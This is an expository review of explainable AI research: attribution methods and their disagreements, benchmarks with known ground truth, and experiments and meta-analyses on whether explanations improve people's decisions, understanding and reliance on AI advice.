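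Interpretable models have the same problem. A reader could misunderstand the minus sign even in a formula as simple as "pressure minus the effect of age". Rudin's proposal makes the formula visible, but to interpret it correctly, readers must also know how the inputs are related in the data.

Haufe and colleagues favour methods that take those relations into account. The simplest, called Pattern, scores each input by how closely it varies with the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, the suppressor. Pattern suits the doctor's question better than SHAP does, but an engineer who saw only these scores might delete age and ruin the model.

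### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. This is usually called the disagreement problem, a term from Krishna, Han and colleagues' work on practitioners' experience. The interviews with organisations suggest that practitioners choose between methods partly by whether the results are stable and partly by whether they look sensible. Haufe and colleagues warn that a company that has to justify a decision could also choose whichever explanation suits it. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

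Benchmarks with known answers should show which method is right. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained networks on artificial data and measured the true importance of each part of the input by changing that part and recording the effect on the output. For images, they used silhouettes of cartoon birds and removed a beak or a wing. The training images included birds with missing parts so that these removals would not confuse the network. For tabular data, they used three inputs and lowered each by one-hundredth of its range. The table below gives results for five methods. Overlap is 1 when a method's importances perfectly match the true ones. Separation measures how well an importance map distinguishes important pixels from random ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

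| Method | Tables: overlap | Images: overlap | Images: separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT (compares activity with a baseline input) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on tables is a success, but the benchmark almost guarantees it by defining true importance as the effect of a tiny change in one input, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients lose points because they instead measure the difference from a baseline of zero. This fits the lesson of the impossibility theorems that users should decide what question they want answered before they choose a method.

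On images, LIME scores best of the five methods on separation and worst on overlap. It first divides the picture into regions, which helps it find the bird, but it doesn't correctly identify which parts of the bird matter. A developer could therefore call LIME the best or the worst of the five by choosing the measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures.

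These researchers measured importance on the trained network, which matters because two equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs. Among other recent benchmarks, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each artificial table with a handcrafted model rather than a trained one, so its developers know exactly how the model works. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places small circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that a network trained to name the shapes looks only at them. This assumption is reasonable because the backgrounds don't predict the shape, but Clark and colleagues' results show that an uninformative part of an image can still affect a network.

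### From planted faults to natural ones

Explanations have also exposed faults that nobody planted. LIME revealed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers, and LRP drew attention to the horse watermark. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper lists further cases, including DeGrave and colleagues' work on networks that relied on shortcuts to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Influence functions have helped researchers find quirks in training data that language models had learned to exploit. These cases show that the methods can find real faults, but not how often they do, because researchers rarely publish cases where a heatmap revealed nothing or led them to investigate a harmless watermark.

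With planted faults, researchers can count misses and false alarms, but only for the faults they choose. Most of these are easier to find than natural ones. The hospital tag was strongly tied to one class and sat in one place. Natural cues are often weaker and spread across the image. For example, a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A method that misses a planted blur will probably miss a fault like that too, but finding a planted tag is weaker evidence that a method would find one.

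The planted tests may be too pessimistic in one respect. A network learns to rely on a tag only if its training data contains tags, so an engineer who browses that data will come across some, and a radiologist would know at once that a tag has nothing to do with bone age. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison on images without the tag leaves out this advantage.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their planted faults with a check that also works on natural faults, once an engineer suspects a visible cue. The engineer can paste the cue, such as a tag, onto a few hundred X-rays that don't have it and count how many predictions change. This requires no heatmap, though a heatmap may prompt the engineer to try it.

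## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A doctor or loan officer deciding a single case usually can't test the model as an engineer would, so they have to judge its advice partly from the explanation. To measure how well this works, researchers give one group advice with an explanation, give a comparison group less help, and count the correct decisions in each. The result depends heavily on what help the comparison group receives.

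### What to compare explanations with

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of explanations in which people made decisions with an AI's help. The table below gives the accuracy in three of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People working with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
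| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

On hotel reviews, scores rise by more than 23 points from the first column to the last, but the people in the last column had both explanations and predictions from a system that was right 87 percent of the time. They would have done better by copying the predictions. A comparison with unaided people therefore mostly measures the effect of the predictions. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers have to give the comparison group the same predictions without explanations.

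An explanation can raise people's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and estimated how much adding explanations to the AI's predictions improved accuracy. Highlighting the words that LIME selected raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights carry no information about the review or the model, but they probably made people more willing to follow the AI, which improved their scores because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

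A good experiment separates cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, to check whether explanations help people rely on the AI more appropriately or just make them agree with it more often.

### Advice from an AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do very well by copying it. Crowd workers did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 Amazon book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

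Each task had around 100 participants per group. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, and the rest saw both with an explanation. For reviews, the explanation could be LIME highlights supporting the predicted label, highlights for both labels, or adaptive highlights, which included the opposing label only when the AI was unsure. One more group saw adaptive highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand. Highlighting doesn't suit the logic questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments for them based on the preparation book.

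The pay encouraged people to think for themselves. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for scoring above 90 or 95 percent, thresholds they could not reach by copying an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. They also learned after each item whether their answer was correct.

On beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone was 84 percent accurate. People who saw the AI's predictions and confidence scores reached 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted label reached 88 percent. Every group that had the AI's advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over predictions and confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks.

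This is partly because, on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a one-percentage-point gain on those adds 0.42 correct answers per person, and a five-point loss on the other eight removes 0.40.

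On book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its predicted label were about 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task, so participants learned to rely on it less. The adaptive explanations, which they had designed to discourage blind trust, made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure but didn't significantly improve accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one, which is harder on a logic question with four options than on a review with two.

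Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. About 42 percent of those shown explanations mentioned using them, but only 5 percent mentioned using them to validate the AI's reasoning.

The comparison group in this experiment had more help than many real users get, because it saw a confidence score. An explanation might add more to a system that shows only a yes or no. But most models can produce a confidence score with little extra work, so a company deciding whether to build explanations has reason to check whether they help more than a score does.

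### The average effect across experiments

A single experiment might have used unusual tasks or poor explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled early experiments from only nine articles and found that explanations had no effect on performance compared with AI predictions alone.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools results from 27 articles, all on classification tasks with right and wrong answers. It compares XAI-based support with no support across 4,589 participants, and with AI predictions alone across 7,706. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, since practice with one could affect their results with the next.

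| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
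| Same, examples of similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 means that a random person with AI and explanations scores higher than a random person with no support about 64 percent of the time. An SMD of 0.09 lowers that to about 52.5 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The effect on accuracy depends on how much people's scores vary. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, the standard deviation was 5 or 6 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point, or one more correct decision in every 200.

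The true figure may well be smaller. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, and the difference between the risk levels was statistically significant. Common problems included not describing how people were assigned to groups and dropping participants afterwards. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies in these articles as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. Haag calls the middle result significant, although the interval in the table includes zero. The low-risk results are compatible with a small benefit, but even the top of their interval, 0.14, would mean the person with explanations scores higher only about 54 percent of the time.

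Feature attributions look better than the other two types of explanation, but chance could easily produce differences this large. The test is also odd for counterfactuals, because their main purpose is to show a refused applicant what would change the decision. They can do that without helping anyone sort cases correctly.

A small average could conceal large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Most of this real variation comes from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average is 0.10 and the share of variation that reflects real differences falls to 15 percent. Removing the most extreme results will always make the rest agree better, but this does suggest that most of the experiments found a similar, very small effect.

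### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for expecting small effects. A method computes its explanation from the case's data and the model's prediction, so someone who has both already has everything the explanation contains. Let *R* be the best average score that anyone could achieve with given information. Then

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

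where *X* is the data about the case, *Ŷ* is the prediction and *Z* is the explanation. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from *Z*. Real people can gain, but only because they overlook or misuse some of what is in front of them, and an explanation may draw their attention to it.

The benefit of explanations depends on how much people miss without them. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. The measured effects of those explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. People are much worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, so explanations could help more there. Guo and colleagues recommend first recording people's decisions without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those decisions lack.

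The equation applies to people who can see everything the model uses. A loan officer who sees only a summary of an applicant's file could learn something new from an explanation that mentions a missed payment. But the lender could also just show the officer the payment record.

### Whether people need to find out when the AI was wrong

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (standardized mean difference −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), though much better than people alone (0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide up the work.

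Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with an SMD of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an SMD of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on two tasks. People classified bird photographs with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to overrule the AI.

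Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations. They argue that people need outcome feedback, meaning they find out the correct answer after making a decision. For example, if an AI often misclassifies sarcastic reviews, its highlights might show that it treated "just wonderful" as praise. But a user will learn to distrust such highlights only after finding out that the AI was wrong in those cases.

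Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that got this feedback. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, with an effect of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). The difference between these effects was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). If feedback caused this difference, most experiments have tested explanations in conditions where they were unlikely to work.

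There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The first result is based on only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. However, the direction of the effect stayed the same when they checked whether the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded could explain it.

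A further problem is that people using AI can outperform both unaided people and the AI alone without benefiting from the explanation. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues' study is one of the ten with feedback. Its groups with explanations outperformed both people and the AI, so they count as evidence for combining explanations with feedback. But the group that saw only predictions and confidence scores did just as well. To test the combination properly, researchers would need four groups that all receive the same predictions: one with explanations, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither.

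Even if feedback turns out to be essential, many decision-makers would struggle to get it. A radiologist may learn within weeks whether a biopsy confirmed a suspected tumour, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Recent experiments that separate the two effects

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on written explanations with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a person earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, an older language model, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had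 been correct.

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. About 23 percent of people who saw the persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30 percent of those who saw only predictions, though this difference could be due to chance.

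This experiment, Bansal and colleagues' and an earlier one on predicting reoffending all gave people both explanations and feedback. The reoffending experiment, run by some of the same researchers as the GPT-4o study, also found that explanations did not improve accuracy. These results count against the idea that feedback is enough to make explanations useful. But people in the GPT-4o study made only 20 decisions after their practice rounds, which may be too few to learn an AI's weaknesses.

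Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's prediction and its explanation separately. They gave 27 people visual puzzles that required choosing the missing panel in a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer, then saw an explanation and could change it again. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after the prediction and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a follow-up with 100 people, all the groups with AI support did far better than unaided people, but neither explanations nor heatmaps significantly improved on the prediction alone.

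The same researchers found a large benefit on LSAT logic questions. They gave 80 people ten questions each and arranged for the AI to answer six correctly.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
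| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The explanations from the language model, ChatGPT-5, helped people in both kinds of case. The group that saw them was also the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60 percent. A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself and may notice its errors, while a description of how a model processed a visual pattern is harder to check.

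This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these recent experiments, but it needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 people, and the figures for wrong advice are based on only four questions per person. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, which looks like a copying error. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants had not benefited from them on the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues got similar results with these explanations, since people who saw them did significantly worse than those who saw the language model's version.

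Developers might also do better by training models to write explanations that improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on the task of telling human-written from AI-generated text. The method uses records of human decisions to build a simulator of how people respond to explanations, then uses the simulator to train a language model. People who saw the resulting explanations were 63.8 percent accurate. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human-written texts, but none raised their accuracy on AI-generated texts above 50 percent.

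The gain over people who saw only the text may partly come from the AI's own judgment, so it is weak evidence of what explanations add to a prediction. The comparison with the other explanations is more informative. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model, which reached 76.4 percent accuracy with ordinary explanations, while real people did little better than chance. Developers who test explanations on simulated users could therefore badly overestimate how much the explanations help real people.

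### Crowd workers, short sessions and right-or-wrong answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conditions unlike those in a hospital or a bank. Berger and colleagues coded the 370 effects in the 2024 data and found that all of them came from laboratory or online settings. For 332 effects, participants took part in a single session. The median number of decisions was 30, which a loan officer might make in a few days. Only 141 effects came from studies that reported paying people for good performance.

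Many of the participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need no special training. Professionals may have more knowledge to check an explanation against and more reason to care about the answer. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments on crowd workers may therefore understate what explanations could do for professionals, although this finding concerns AI help in general rather than explanations specifically.

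The same analysis found larger gains over unaided people in studies where the AI gave explanations. This need not contradict the 2024 result, because the comparison group had no AI, and studies with explanations may also have used better systems or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

Longer use could improve or worsen the results. Over several months, a doctor might learn which explanations signal a mistake, or might stop reading them. The experiments also provide little evidence about Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models, because most of the studies that Haag pooled used post hoc methods.

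Classification tasks leave out much of what decision-makers do. A loan officer can ask for another document, offer a smaller loan or pass the case to a colleague, and an explanation might help with any of these without changing how often the officer correctly predicts a default. Accuracy also doesn't measure speed. Among the people in Bansal and colleagues' sample who mentioned using the highlights, 27 percent of those working on beer reviews and 32 percent of those working on book reviews said they helped them read faster. An explanation that let a moderator review twice as many posts with the same accuracy would be valuable, but its SMD in Haag's analysis would be zero.

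## Experiments on understanding and trust

On average, explanations make people's decisions only slightly more accurate, but DARPA also wanted users to understand AI systems and trust them appropriately. An explanation could achieve both goals without changing how anyone decides a particular case. For example, an operator who knows that a drone navigates badly in fog can keep it on the ground.

### What DARPA's programme found

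Between 2017 and 2021, eleven teams developed explainable systems for DARPA's programme, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them through the tasks, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Turek, the programme's second manager, lists the main findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could hinder performance.

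If explanations help most when the AI is wrong, they do what DARPA hoped. But Turek gives no effect sizes, and the summary cites a report from May 2019, about halfway through the programme. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks.

The programme's results are also hard to compare. DARPA had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a variety of tasks. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its experiments. This probably improved the experiments, but nobody can use their results to rank the methods.

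In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists looked at scans for signs of a collapsed lung. An algorithm explained its answers by showing similar cases it had learned from. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition itself. That counts as understanding the algorithm, but Turek reports no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, so we can't tell how much the examples helped.

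The managers had also asked the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the developers' results. In their 2021 retrospective, they called this "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptions of how explanation works, which helped with designing experiments. Developers therefore still have to test an explanation on people to see whether it works. The managers also found no one solution that suits everyone, because a doctor needs a different explanation from a patient or a review board. They thought software that adapts its explanations to each of these readers was well beyond the state of the art.

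Some explanation techniques improved accuracy instead of reducing it, which was a better result than DARPA had expected. Guided Zoom, for example, checks whether an image classifier is using the same kind of evidence as it did in training, and revises the answer if not. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft, and users benefit without having to read an explanation.

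### Predicting what a model will do

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, participants predicted which part of the map the AI would attack next. They then saw its choice, and most also saw an explanation. One group saw heatmaps of the AI's attention, another saw bars showing its predicted rewards, and a third saw both.

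At the end, participants described how the AI worked. Only those who had seen both kinds of explanation described it significantly better than those who had seen none. In every group, the accuracy of people's predictions varied greatly between situations, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice, even over two-hour sessions.

People might do better with a model simple enough to read than with a complicated game-playing AI. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see the formula, while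 others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed each prediction before they saw it. Those who could see the two-input formula came closest, so by this measure they understood the model best. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst. Eight visible numbers seem to have been too many to use, even though most researchers would call such a model interpretable.

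Understanding the formula didn't help people use it. Participants followed the predictions of the visible two-input formula no more closely than those of the hidden eight-input one, although copying the predictions would have made them more accurate on average.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. They also gave less accurate estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Both groups did worse on that apartment than people who had no model.

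A second experiment with lower prices produced the same results, but a third, in which people made their own estimates before they learned about the model, did not. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual apartments removed the difference between the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible numbers distracted people from the odd layouts. The 2021 version of the paper adds a second possible explanation. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction just before making their own estimates. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed it well, so their own estimates may have started from a figure that was too high.

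The harm may therefore depend on the order in which people see things. But the researchers report no improvement in catching errors in any of the four experiments, which weakens one argument for Rudin's interpretable models. This result doesn't refute Rudin, because a defence lawyer with a week to study three rules is much better placed to catch errors than a crowd worker pricing twelve apartments.

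### Liking an explanation

Researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, partly because this is much easier than testing what they have understood. One way to check these ratings is to see whether people also approve of explanations that contain no information, which psychologists call placebic. Eiband and colleagues found in a small study of a nutrition app that placebic explanations raised people's trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also cites evidence that giving people an explanation can increase their trust, whatever its quality.

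*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic and useful explanations in chess puzzles. Crowd workers practised two tactics, forks and pins, and an AI agent recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, with higher scores for fewer moves and less time.

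| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who had seen informative explanations did significantly better on the test than those who had seen placebic ones. But the groups gave similar ratings for how satisfied they were and how well the agent had explained things, so people didn't seem to notice which explanations had taught them something.

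Neither kind of explanation received significantly higher ratings than no explanation, so the data do not support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations raise satisfaction, regardless of quality. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people per group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference. The test results are uncertain too, because they cover only 70 people after the researchers excluded unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, and people given informative explanations did not do significantly better than those given none.

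Satisfaction surveys could still easily mislead developers, since a survey of these players would have given no reason to choose the informative explanations over the empty ones.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Ratings of trust also do not reliably predict whether people will agree with an AI. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust in the AI used its explanations slightly more often. People who trusted it less turned to the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Yet higher trust did not go with more agreement, and in two of the three groups, people who reported more trust agreed with the AI significantly less often.

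To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to look at how people respond to both good and bad advice. Suppose three doctors each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right 80 times.

| Doctor | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
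| C | 76 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 88 |

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A and B are equally accurate, although A accepts all of the AI's advice and B rejects eight wrong recommendations and eight correct ones. B and C both accept the advice 84 times, but C is much better at choosing what to reject. Measuring only accuracy or only agreement would miss some of these differences.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, and the odds of a correct decision rose by about 16 percent. The effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

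Even the full table can give the AI too much credit, because it counts a doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis as accepting the AI's right advice, even though the advice made no difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter approach from 2023 that leaves such cases out. It measures how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in the review use this approach.

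To use it, researchers must ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. This may make people look more careful than they would be at work, where the advice often appears immediately.

Morrison and colleagues have extended the stricter approach to cover correct advice that comes with a wrong explanation. For example, a doctor might see a correct diagnosis next to a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the scan. Rejecting the diagnosis would count as under-reliance, even though the doctor had checked the reasoning, as users of XAI are supposed to do. If explanations are often unfaithful, the users who read them most carefully could make some of the worst decisions.

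### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people may over-rely on AI because they form a general impression of its competence and follow it, rather than examining each explanation. They tested three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to prevent this. One showed the AI's suggestion only if the user clicked a button, another made users decide first and then let them revise their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds.

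In the experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. It picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The table shows how people chose the ingredient on meals where the AI was wrong.

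| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Explanations shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong choice | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, including when people decided first rather than waited. Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent), because they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

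A hospital might still prefer the forcing designs if following a wrong recommendation does more harm than ignoring a right one. But users rated these designs as more complex, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its design by user ratings would therefore probably get more over-reliance. People who trusted the AI more followed its wrong ingredient choices more often, but didn't follow its right ones more often.

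The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, from 2 to 11 percent on meals where the AI was wrong. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

Dodge and colleagues had more success with a longer procedure, adapted from the reviews the US Army holds after exercises. Participants following it predicted what a game-playing AI should do, watched what it did, studied an explanation, and wrote down why it had acted that way and how it could improve. All participants in the study knew this kind of game but had no background in AI. Those who followed the procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, than those who had the same explanations without it. The procedure would take too long to use on every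 loan application, but it could suit an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system.

### Making explanations cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a reasonable choice. Suppose someone earns 10 pence per correct answer and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Copying the AI earns 8 pence per question on average. If checking would catch every mistake, it would add 2 pence, so it is worthwhile only if the person would make the effort for that amount.

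On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. Many explanations in earlier experiments did not. For example, checking a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

Finding the way out of a maze can take a long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not affect over-reliance. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also over-relied less when a correct answer paid more.

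This fits both DARPA's finding that the task has to be hard enough and the large benefit that Cohen and colleagues saw on logic questions. It is less encouraging for lending. A loan officer can read a list of Shapley values in seconds, but the list does not make it easier to check whether the applicant will repay.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

The designs so far all give people a recommendation at some point. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision-support systems should often not give one. Most XAI systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Under Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", a doctor would choose which diagnoses to consider, and the system would show the evidence for and against each one.

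One way to measure such evidence is the weight of evidence, usually defined as

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

where *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is a piece of evidence. If a symptom is four times as likely in patients with a disease as in patients without it, its weight is +2, using logarithms to base 2. A test result that is half as likely in patients with the disease has a weight of −1. If the two are independent, they add up to +1, which doubles the odds of the disease.

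Miller wants to keep existing XAI methods, since feature attributions and similar cases can also serve as evidence. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be better when an organisation makes decisions at scale. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), evaluative AI takes more mental effort, so it suits fields such as medicine and law, where the stakes are high and experts have time to explore the options.

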